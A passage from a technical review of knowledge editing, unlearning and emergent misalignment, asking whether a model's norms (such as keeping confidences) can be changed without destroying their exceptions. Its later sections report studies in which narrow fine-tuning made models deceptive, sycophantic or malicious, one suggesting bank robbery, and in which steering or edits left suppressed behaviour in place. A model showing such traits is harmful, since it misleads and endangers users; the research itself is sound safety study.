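Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, measured both kinds of spillover for MEMIT, an extension of ROME that can insert many facts at once. When they asked three edited models about another property of the same subject, the models gave the newly inserted answer more probability than the correct one in 70 to 75 per cent of cases. This happened in 18 to 21 per cent of cases when they asked about the same property of another subject. An edit to a norm could spill over in the same way. If the key for a confidentiality edit represented only that the text concerns a secret, the edit would affect every question about secrets, including those where disclosure is right.

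Cohen and colleagues found that a subject's popularity had mixed effects. After an edit added a sibling, GPT-2 was more likely to still name the person's other siblings if the person was popular. But it was worse at drawing logical conclusions about popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on those conclusions was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts to update.

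Two other papers link unwanted ripples to overlap between facts inside the model. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes them mainly to correlations between the model's representations of facts. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tests whether an edit spreads more successfully between facts with similar gradients, meaning that the same weight changes would strengthen both. In the two-weight example, these two kinds of overlap are the same because each output's gradient is its key.

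It is not always clear which ripple effects an edit should have. *ChainEdit* (2025) gives the example of an edit that makes A and B siblings. Siblings have the same father, so either A's father or B's father has to change, but logic does not determine which. Changes to norms raise similar questions. If a developer strengthens the duty to keep confidences, the exception that lets lawyers reveal them when suing for unpaid fees might shrink or stay as it is. The edited rule does not settle this, so the developer has to decide.

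In RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues got the best results by putting the new fact in a prompt that began with "Imagine that", without changing any weights. On the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, this beat ROME by an average of 29 points. When it failed, the model was more likely than with ROME to decline to answer rather than give a wrong answer. A prompt leaves the original rule and its exceptions in the weights, so the model can still use them to work out what follows from the new fact.

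### Where to make the change

If a model stored a rule and its exceptions in different places, an editor might hope to find the rule and change only that place. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then restored the original activations one at a time, and restoring the layer 15 activation at the last word of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs in the middle layers accounted for much of the effect, so their editing method, ROME, changes one of these MLPs.

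In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, they compared the tracing effect in several layers with the success of ROME edits in those layers. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent.

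Hase and colleagues found that ROME worked almost equally well in most layers, with average scores above 96 per cent in every layer they tested except the last. They suggest that an edit can override information stored elsewhere in the model, since each layer adds to the same running vector. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, with other editing methods, and tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. Results were much the same when they measured success by rephrased questions or by locality.

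If edits succeed in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores that fact, though researchers often treat it as evidence that they have found the location. Likewise, an edit that changes a norm and spares an exception would not show that the model stores the two separately, since the edit might have overridden the norm from somewhere else. The experiment covered only short factual prompts and two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

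### Editing rules of grammar

Grammar is a clearer test of rule editing than facts are, because one rule governs many sentences. Niu and colleagues studied the rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses".

They searched BERT for neurons that strongly affected its choice of word. One neuron stood out for both singular words, "this" and "that", and another for both plural words, "these" and "those". Suppressing either neuron shifted the probabilities of words that express number, but it had only a limited effect on which word BERT chose, so most of its grammar must have survived. A model can therefore use more than the neurons most clearly linked to a rule when it follows that rule.

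ROME did not change the grammatical rule either; it affected only the word that Niu and colleagues edited. Its edits to facts were also inconsistent. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital, but edited models often failed this test. They also failed when the researchers replaced a word with a synonym, such as "toothache" with "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME stores each direction of a fact separately.

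Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, not knowledge. Whether or not that description is right, an edit that changes only one wording of a rule will leave most exceptions intact because it also leaves most of the rule intact. High locality scores therefore mean little unless the edit has also changed the model's answers on new cases that follow the rule.

### Editing rules of mathematics and physics

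In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to change whole rules. They collected 200 rules from mathematics and physics and replaced each with a false version. For example, they changed the geometric mean of a and b from √(a × b) to √(a + b). Each rule was given as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance, such as √(16 + 9) = 5 for the false geometric mean.

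Causal tracing in GPT-J linked formulas and descriptions most strongly to layers 2 to 4 and instances to layers 13 to 15. The three other models studied had a similar split. The editing method DMLE therefore makes one change in early layers for the formula and description, and another in middle layers for the instance.

Rule understanding measures how consistently a model uses the edited rule across the three forms, and instance portability measures whether it can apply the rule to numbers. Averaged over four models, DMLE beat the best competing method by 50.19 percentage points on rule understanding and 13.91 on instance portability.

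| Method | Rule understanding (%) | Instance portability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 19.63 | 39.92 |
| New rule stated in the prompt | 29.13 | 50.58 |
| Separate edits for all three forms, same layers | 82.50 | 50.58 |
| Separate edits for all three forms, different layers | 84.88 | 63.92 |
| DMLE | 87.63 | 64.58 |

Most of the improvement in rule understanding appears when the method edits all three forms of a rule, even if it makes every change in the same layers. The competing methods edited one form at a time, and Wang and colleagues averaged the results. The large gain is therefore mainly evidence that an editing method has to cover every form of a rule, rather than that the forms need different layers.

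Moving the edits to different layers helped the model apply the rule to numbers. This seems to conflict with the finding that tracing is a poor guide to editing, but Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, whereas Wang and colleagues chose layers from averages over many rules. Wang and colleagues also didn't test edits in widely separated layers that tracing had not selected, so the benefit may come from spreading the changes out.

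A norm can also take several forms. A model may be able to state that a lawyer must keep confidences, explain why, and decide what to do in a particular case. If these abilities depend on different layers, an edit could change what the model says about an exception but not whether it applies the exception, or the reverse.

The benchmark contains little evidence about exceptions. Wang and colleagues left out "heavily conditional" rules because it was hard to write matching formulas, descriptions and instances for them. That excludes many of the rules most like norms. Even on the simpler rules that remained, DMLE's locality scores ranged from 34 to 52 per cent, so it still caused many unwanted changes elsewhere, even though it edited the rules better.

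### What an edit's examples leave open

Ye and colleagues argue that these failures all occur because the examples used for an edit do not determine how the model should behave on other inputs. If a prompt has zero probability in the edit data, two models can fit those data perfectly and still continue the prompt in opposite ways, so a better fit cannot distinguish between them.

In the two-weight example, raising the output for ordinary secrets to +3 requires the first weight to be 3 but doesn't constrain the second, w₂. Every value of w₂ therefore fits the developer's example equally well, but the output for the dangerous secret is 2.4 + 0.6w₂, which can be any number. The plain update leaves w₂ at −3 and loses the exception. The update with L = 9 sets w₂ to −5.04 and keeps the exception. Holding the exception at exactly −1 would require w₂ to be −5.67.

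The choice between such solutions depends on a method's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour one solution over others that fit the data. Editing only one layer is an inductive bias, and so is the matrix C. Ye and colleagues point out that such biases can be ambiguous. MEMIT changes the value that a subject's key retrieves, which fits both "give the new answer to this question about Curie" and "give the new answer whenever Curie comes up". The spillover to other questions about the same subject suggests that edited models often do the second.

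One remedy is to add more examples, including cases that should stay the same. This handles the situations the examples cover, but it takes more work and leaves unlisted exceptions undetermined. Ye and colleagues propose relying on the model's own reasoning instead. They edited recent chat models with standard methods and asked them complex questions in ordinary conversation, without special prompts. The models often combined the new fact with what they already knew and reached the right conclusion, and more capable models did this better. Earlier tests had usually asked a model to complete a sentence immediately, which left it no room to reason.

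This could help preserve exceptions to norms that a model can work out by reasoning. A model edited to follow a stricter rule about secrets might still conclude that saving a life matters more, if the edit has not damaged that principle or the model's use of it. Reasoning would not help with arbitrary exceptions such as "went". The experiments concerned facts and did not test either kind of exception. A model might also reason its way to an exception that the developer had meant to remove.

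### Constraining the update

Another approach is to penalise changes to whatever the model should keep. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a standard objective for choosing a change Δ to the weights:

‖ΔK₁ − E‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖².

K₁ contains the keys for the new edits, and E is the difference between the values they should retrieve and the ones they retrieve now. Kₚ contains keys from earlier edits, and K₀ contains keys from a sample of ordinary text. The first term makes the new edits work, and the other two penalize changes to what the keys in Kₚ and K₀ retrieve.

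AlphaEdit, a widely used method, is stricter. It identifies the directions that K₀ uses more than a set threshold and removes them from the update altogether. In the two-weight example, if the exception's key is protected, the update can change the weights only at right angles to that key. Raising the rule to +3 then gives the weights (3, −5.67), and the exception stays at exactly −1. An exception too rare to reach the threshold gets no protection from this step.

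Yang and colleagues found that only a few dozen directions in Llama-3-8B exceeded AlphaEdit's default threshold, so the method left nearly all directions open to change. Turning this protection off hardly affected the results, and most of AlphaEdit's stability came from a general penalty on the size of the update. Lowering the threshold protected more directions and improved locality, but the edits worked less well because some of the protected directions were also needed for the new facts. An exception that resembles its rule creates the same conflict, because editing the rule requires changing directions that the exception also uses.

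Their own method, FisherEdit, protects individual weights instead of directions. It replaces the last term of the objective with

λ Σ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and Fᵢⱼ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to one weight. To estimate F, they averaged the squared gradients over 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then made a long series of edits to Llama-3-8B. On CounterFact, FisherEdit scored 99.9 per cent for reliability and 75.7 for locality, compared with 99.8 and 73.3 for AlphaEdit. Earlier methods coped badly with so many edits, and ROME's reliability fell to 33.8 per cent. The gains in locality over AlphaEdit on two other models were less than one percentage point.

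The two-weight example shows a weakness in FisherEdit. The key for ordinary secrets is (1, 0), so changing the second weight would add to the penalty without helping the new edit. The method therefore leaves that weight unchanged and cannot use it to offset the harm to the exception, however common the exception is. It can preserve the exception only by weakening the edit. To keep the exception below zero, the rule could rise to no more than 2.25 instead of 3. The example exaggerates the problem because real keys rarely contain so many zeros, but a penalty on separate weights generally does not account for combinations of weights.

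Constraints of this kind may even direct changes towards rare exceptions. F estimates the loss curvature for each weight, averaged over a sample of text. Merullo and colleagues found that removing the components with low average curvature damaged recitation and recall of rare facts most. An edit that avoids sensitive weights has to change less sensitive ones, which some rare cases may depend on. Yang and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

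A developer who can identify an exception in advance can protect it more directly by adding its keys to Kₚ or K₀ and giving them enough weight. With a very heavy weight, the two-weight example again gives (3, −5.67) and leaves the exception at −1. The developer would need keys for many wordings of each exception, since protecting "my client has poisoned the reservoir" may do little to protect the case of a patient who tells a doctor about a planned attack. If an exception's keys are almost the same as the rule's, a change to this layer can alter one output and keep the other fixed only by using very large weights, so the edit would have to be made where the model represents the difference more clearly.

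## Does unlearning spare the cases that should be kept?

Researchers have used unlearning to try to remove private information, passages from books and hazardous knowledge from models. A developer might also want to stop a model from passing on secrets it hears in confidence, while making sure it still warns somebody whose life is in danger. Experiments suggest that this will be difficult, because most unlearning methods damage harmless material close to what they remove, sometimes with little change in scores on general tests. These experiments used facts and exam questions, and none tested norms.

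### The forget set and the retain set

The developer needs two collections of examples. The forget set contains outputs that the model should stop producing, such as replies that reveal a secret. The retain set contains outputs that it should keep, and often consists of general text such as Wikipedia articles. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, explain that most methods then minimise

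−λ₁F + λ₂R,

where F is the model's error on the forget set, R is its error on the retain set, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, training raises the error on the forget set while holding down the error on the retain set.

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same formula for knowledge editing and unlearning, treating both as moving some of a model's predictions towards a target while keeping the rest unchanged. The target in editing is a new answer, while unlearning uses a neutral distribution that favours no particular answer, so the developer specifies what the model should not do but not what it should do instead.

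The oldest family of methods is gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the activations at one layer towards a random direction when the model reads forget examples, and holds them near their original values when it reads retain examples. Weight divergence uses only the retain set. It trains the model on that set while pushing the weights as far as possible from where they started, so it can damage anything the retain set does not cover, whether or not it resembles the target.

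### Why exceptions are so exposed

Suppose an employee tells an AI office assistant, in confidence, about a gambling debt, and the assistant reveals it when the manager asks what the employee said. This exchange belongs in the forget set. Now suppose the employee has instead confessed to loosening the brakes on the manager's car. The assistant again reveals the secret when the manager asks, but this time it should. Both exchanges contain a confidence, a question from the manager and a disclosure, and they differ only in that the second secret puts the manager in danger.

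A small step of gradient ascent on the forget set raises the error on a retained case by about η(g · h), where η is the step size, g is the gradient of the error on the forget set, and h is the gradient of the error on the retained case. An exception shares most of its features with the forget set, so g · h, the overlap between the gradients, is likely to be large.

The two-weight example from knowledge editing shows the effect. An ordinary secret has the key (1, 0) and a secret about danger has the key (0.8, 0.6). This time, a positive score means the model reveals the secret. Both weights start at 1, so the ordinary secret scores 1 and the dangerous one scores 1.4. Gradient ascent on ordinary disclosures lowers the first weight and doesn't change the second.

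| First weight | Score for ordinary secret | Score for dangerous secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, revealed | 1.4, revealed |
| −0.5 | −0.5, withheld | 0.2, revealed |
| −3 | −3, withheld | −1.8, withheld |

Stopping early spares the exception, but only by a narrow margin. A retain set of encyclopedia articles would not help, because they use neither feature. Adding dangerous secrets to the retain set would help, because training could then raise the second weight to about 6.3 and hold the exception's score at 1.4.

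In real models too, unlearning's effect on a retained fact depends on how similar that fact is to the forgotten ones. *GONE* (2026) finds that, after unlearning, the probability of the right answer differs by 10 per cent between the most and least similar retained facts. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same tendency when it compares a model's written answers before and after unlearning.

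The choice of forget examples also affects how much retained knowledge is damaged. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses gradient overlaps to trace the damage from forget sets that mix facts the model had memorised with facts it had never seen. Nearly all the damage came from the unseen facts, which didn't need erasing. A developer who filled the forget set with invented disclosures that the model would never have made might similarly do harm for no benefit.

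Even perfect unlearning would cause some losses. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), which studies image classifiers, therefore compares each unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set, and counts only the losses that retraining would have avoided. This standard is fair for image classifiers but too lenient for norms. A model retrained without examples of disclosure might never learn that danger can justify disclosure, so the standard wouldn't count the loss of that exception, even though the developer would want to keep it.

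### Forgetting one attribute of invented people

With real text, researchers can only sample what a model knows. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, avoided this by training small language models entirely on artificial facts. The simplest version had 120,000 subjects, each with six attributes comparable to a person's birthplace or employer. Each attribute's value was chosen at random from 400 possibilities. After training, the model recalled about 95 per cent of the facts.

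To make the model forget one attribute, Iofinova and Alistarh trained it to give the same value for every subject. They used only 5 per cent of the facts about that attribute, but the change spread to nearly all the subjects. Half of the training examples came from the other five attributes and served as a retain set, but accuracy on those attributes still fell to between 70 and 80 per cent.

The damage surprised Iofinova and Alistarh, because the model could have kept all its knowledge and just learned a fixed reply to one kind of question. The attributes were independent of one another, so related content cannot explain the damage. It more likely came from shared weights. But the researchers had deliberately given the model about as many facts as it could hold, and the damage might be smaller in a model with room to spare.

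*KnowledgeSmith* compares unlearning with editing on more realistic material. Luo and colleagues arranged facts in hierarchies, from general (what the DNA double helix is) to specific (when scientists discovered it), and changed facts at each level in 13 models. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning. A language model then classified the failures in the resulting models' written answers.

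| Failure | Editing (%) | Unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old knowledge remains | 20 | 35 |
| Change spreads to related facts | 35 | 15 |
| Answers contradict each other | 30 | 12 |
| Unrelated tasks get worse | 18 | 10 |

Unlearning appears to affect neighbouring facts less than editing does in this paper, but it may simply have changed less overall. With ten training examples, Llama 3 8B chose the new answer on 16.7 per cent of multiple-choice questions after unlearning and 25 per cent after editing. Guessing among four options would also give 25 per cent. The unlearning method trained the models on replacement facts as well, so the experiment did not test removal alone. The paper is contradictory about whether changes spread more from general facts or from specific ones, so the question that matters most for a norm and its narrower exceptions remains open.

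### Questions close to a forgotten topic

Locality scores for edits can miss damage to close neighbours, and so can the usual tests of unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) therefore measured neighbours separately in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B to try to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. They then tested the model on questions about that knowledge, on ordinary exam questions in virology, college biology and computer security, and on exam questions in other subjects.

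Three methods did almost nothing, and four wrecked the model's general ability. The remaining five reduced accuracy on the neighbouring subjects by 56 to 91 per cent as much as they reduced it on the hazardous questions. RMU, for example, cut accuracy by 48.4 per cent of its original value on the hazardous questions and by 27.9 per cent on the neighbouring subjects.

Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much each method changed the model's sensitivity to its weights, using squared gradients as FisherEdit does. Across all 12 methods, selectivity by this internal measure had almost no correlation with selectivity in the model's answers. For example, one method changed sensitivity by 17.8 per cent on neighbouring text and only 7.6 per cent on the target text, yet accuracy on the neighbouring subjects fell by just 6.6 per cent. Either the internal changes were harmless or the exam questions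 did not detect the harm.

A neighbour can also be an ordinary question in an unusual setting. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put a question about hazardous knowledge before each of a set of general exam questions from the MMLU test. The model had to answer only the harmless question, whose correct answer had not changed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Zephyr 7B, an open chat model.

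| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU alone | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |

The first two columns show that RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous questions nearly to the level of guessing, and on general questions by less than two points. But when a hazardous question came first, accuracy on the same general questions also fell nearly to the level of guessing. In another example, the model correctly answered that chlorophyll makes plants green, but produced nonsense when the question followed a preface about biosecurity.

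Ling and colleagues attribute this to where the activations end up. RMU and gradient ascent move activations away from the forgotten topic, whether or not later layers can use the result. Their own method, RA², records typical activations from retain text and pulls each activation from forget text towards the nearest of them. When they reversed this pull, accuracy after a hazardous question fell from 43.0 to 24.0 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU alone rose slightly. The direction of the change therefore mattered in a way that the general test did not reveal.

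RA² still lost about 14 points when a hazardous question came first. It would address only part of the problem for a norm. Activations typical of ordinary text might keep the model fluent when a secret involves danger, but the model could still make the wrong decision about disclosing it.

### Does separate storage make unlearning safer?

If unlearning damages neighbouring knowledge because it shares weights or activations with the forget set, the damage should be smaller in a model that keeps the two apart. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles but varied how far each separated biology from everything else.

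The researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They then trained models with a method in which articles on biology could change only the reserved weights. The researchers also switched those weights off for some of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them. One model never trained this way, one did throughout, and the others did for 20 to 80 per cent of their training. The more of this training a model had, the further apart its activations for biology and for other subjects were.

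Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology from all six models with weighted gradient ascent, RMU and weight divergence, without using information about which weights were reserved. They compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. With gradient ascent and RMU, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the model with ordinary training. With weight divergence, the advantage was only a factor of 1.3, which was within the margin of error.

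They also tested medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and were not in the retain set. Separation again reduced the damage about fourfold with gradient ascent. The trend was weaker with weight divergence, and RMU showed no clear pattern, perhaps because it did so little damage.

This is the best causal evidence that the way a model stores knowledge affects what unlearning destroys. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may also have changed other properties of the models. The separation was also between whole subjects, such as biology and history, which have much less in common than a norm and its exceptions. Experimenters would need to repeat the test with a rule and its exceptions to learn whether the benefit carries over.

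### Forgotten facts that a user supplies

The experiment that comes closest to testing a legitimate exception uses facts that a model should no longer recall but may still use. A person might ask a developer to erase their private details from a model, then mention them in a conversation and expect a sensible reply. Sharing a confidence with consent is a similar exception, because the information is the same and only the permission to use it has changed.

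Peng and colleagues tested this with a benchmark of invented authors. They used six methods to make Gemma 2B and Qwen3 8B forget 5 per cent of the authors, then asked about those authors with the answer included in the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at answering these questions. On Gemma, performance fell by 15.5 to 100 per cent. After unlearning with RMU, the model answered one such question by repeating the fragment "den".

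UNDIAL, the method that did the least harm, sets new targets for the examples to be forgotten instead of only penalising the old answers. It was also less effective at removing the facts. Its low harm, like the results from RA², suggests that neighbours are better preserved when the developer specifies what should replace the forgotten output.

Peng and colleagues then added a third term to the objective:

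−λ₁F + λ₂R + λ₃C.

The term C measures how far the model's predictions differ from the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten fact. Adding this term to three of the methods raised the average score for using supplied facts, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. The models still forgot the facts about as well as before. A model can therefore learn to treat nearly identical questions differently if training includes both kinds.

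For the confidence norm, the equivalent would be to train on dangerous secrets alongside ordinary ones. This exception may be harder to learn, because the model has to judge from the details of a conversation whether somebody is in danger. In the experiment, the permitted cases followed a fixed format that showed the answer. The added term also covered the same facts as the test, so the results do not show whether protecting one exception would protect another that the developer had not thought of.

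Choosing a retain set closer to the forgotten material, without such an explicit term, has had smaller effects. When *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaces general Wikipedia text with facts related to the forgotten ones, the score on neighbouring facts rises from 0.564 to 0.584 with one method and from 0.603 to 0.616 with another. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes sampling the retained examples nearest to the forget set more often during training. A developer could also sample known exceptions more often.

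### Removed or only suppressed?

The usual tests of unlearning measure only a model's answers, so they cannot distinguish knowledge that has been removed from knowledge that the model still has but no longer expresses.

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied edits that appear to succeed but leave the old knowledge in place. In one test, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to every question edited with AlphaEdit, but in some contexts it went back to the old answer between 35 and 73 per cent of the time. The researchers selected cases prone to this problem, so the rate for edits in general would be lower.

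They traced the old answers partly to a few attention heads in the later layers. After an edit with ROME, switching off these heads lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57 to 36 per cent and raised that of the new one from 16 to 21 per cent. They found a similar pattern in models that had supposedly unlearned a fact. Removing the most important directions from certain heads' outputs reduced the probability of the old answer from 54 to 29 per cent, so these heads still carried some of the information that unlearning was supposed to remove.

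Iofinova and Alistarh also found signs of suppression in their artificial data. In one version, each subject had two attributes with two possible values, and the attributes always matched. When they fine-tuned all the weights to make the model forget the first attribute, it still recalled the second almost perfectly, so anyone who knew that the attributes matched could work out the first. Fine-tuning restricted to smaller changes removed more of the second attribute, so the outcome depended on both the method and how the facts were related.

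Suppressed knowledge can return, and it is hard to predict which knowledge will. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) finds that a fact's connections to other knowledge help predict whether it survives unlearning. But the relationship runs in opposite directions for two unlearning methods, so well-connected facts are not always the hardest to remove.

An exception that seems lost may therefore only be masked. In Ling and colleagues' test, the model could still answer most of the harmless questions when they appeared alone, so unlearning had not erased the answers. A model trained to stop revealing secrets might likewise still answer, when asked, that danger justifies a warning, but fail to give the warning because the conversation resembles the forget set. A developer might be able to restore a masked exception with a little further training, but would have to teach a lost one again.

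Unlearning may also suppress the norm without removing it. Suppose a developer tries to remove the norm of keeping confidences, and the model then reveals ordinary secrets in every test. The norm may still be in the weights and affect what the model does in other contexts. Any exceptions that survived could still depend on it, so unlearning is as weak a test as editing of whether the exceptions are stored separately from the norm.

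## Are behavioural norms and their exceptions stored separately?

Few studies have addressed this question directly. As with verbs, the direct test would be to weaken the norm inside a model and check whether its exceptions survive, but we know of no study that has done this. Researchers have trained models to misbehave in one narrow area and measured how far the misbehaviour spread. They have also looked inside models for the signals that accompany harmful requests and refusals. Unlike most of the experiments on words, sums and facts, these concern conduct, but they mostly test the norms and not the exceptions.

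### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

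Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause misalignment.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a very large number of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for directions that had become more active after the bad training, then tested them by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. One direction had an especially strong effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and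 subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. They named it the "toxic persona" because in ordinary text it was active mainly for quotations from morally questionable characters.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character helps the model fit new training examples of such advice. The same character also gives bad advice about money, so the model may start to do so too.

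This is evidence that different norms share a component, but it is weaker evidence about how exceptions are stored. Under all three accounts of storage, a change to a broad rule can spread to many cases. The accounts differ on what happens to the exceptions, and the questions used to measure emergent misalignment do not include any. Nobody checked, for example, whether a misaligned model would still break a confidence to save a life.

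Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a similar amount of good health advice worked almost as well. But the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training can therefore remove most of the broad misalignment while leaving some of the tendency to write insecure code, which suggests that the original fine-tuning had changed something specific to code as well as the shared component.

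Unlearning may carry a similar risk. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) links emergent misalignment to removing narrow material from a model.

### How broad is the shared component?

Later work supports the role of such directions in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found that steering an aligned model along a single direction could make as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these directions and found many stories about villains and domination.

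If one component controlled all misconduct, different kinds of misconduct should increase together. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this on eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of behaviour and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If r is how often a model shows a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ how often it does afterwards, their score is

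Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 0.5 to 0.75, for example, scores 0.5, because it covers half the distance to the worst possible rate. The table gives average scores over the 13 datasets for five of the models. Sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
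| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B have similar overall scores, but only Qwen3 8B became much more sycophantic. Gemma 4 31B became more deceptive and otherwise changed little. Domingues and colleagues also asked each fine-tuned model the eight questions researchers usually use to measure emergent misalignment. The results correlated strongly with the average change (0.84) but left about 40 per cent of the variation between the models' profiles unexplained.

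A shared component and several more specific ones would produce this pattern. But Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and used language models to judge the answers. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may have raised its score. The result for Qwen3.8 may reflect its unusual design, because the fine-tuning method could change attention in only 16 of its 64 layers.

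The effects of fine-tuning also spread unevenly within a single model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmless a model's answers to different questions would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training and test questions in similar directions, and the shifts were more alike where the activations had overlapped more beforehand. We would expect this from a graded system, in which training on one case affects similar cases more than dissimilar ones.

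Zhang and colleagues also tried to make a model learn risky financial advice without becoming broadly misaligned. They varied how the size of the updates changed during training, but no run produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. They cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misalignment confined to one subject.

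### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a simpler way to find directions linked to conduct, which they call persona vectors. Researchers first prompt a model to show a trait, then prompt it to avoid the trait. They average one layer's activations over each set of answers and subtract:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻,

where h̄⁺ is the average for answers that show the trait and h̄⁻ the average for those that do not. An answer that shows the trait "evil", for instance, might advise someone who has found a neighbour's wallet to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. Adding a multiple of v to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

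These directions form long before developers teach a model any norms. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits in copies of OLMo 3 7B saved during pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns to predict text. They could extract working vectors after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although humour took much longer to appear than evil. Vectors from these early copies still steered the finished chat model. Later training had made the model less likely to show traits such as evil but had not removed their directions.

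A chat model's norm against cruelty may therefore consist partly of keeping an older direction inactive. Some legitimate exceptions could require that direction, such as writing a villain's cruel lines for a play. The directions that Vetter and colleagues studied are linked to stories about villains. Removing such a direction to prevent cruelty might also make the model worse at fiction, though these studies did not test this.

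Changing one trait can also affect others. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added a persona vector while fine-tuning models on examples of a bad trait, so that training would not need to build the trait into the weights. They then removed the vector. With a vector for hallucination, or making things up, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5 7B carried out fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent as they increased the steering strength. Hallucination fell much less, and stayed at 70 per cent or above in all three models. Hallucination and refusal seem to overlap inside the models, although the hallucination examples had probably weakened refusal in the first place, and the vector may only have prevented that damage. Each result comes from a single run.

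### Why a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

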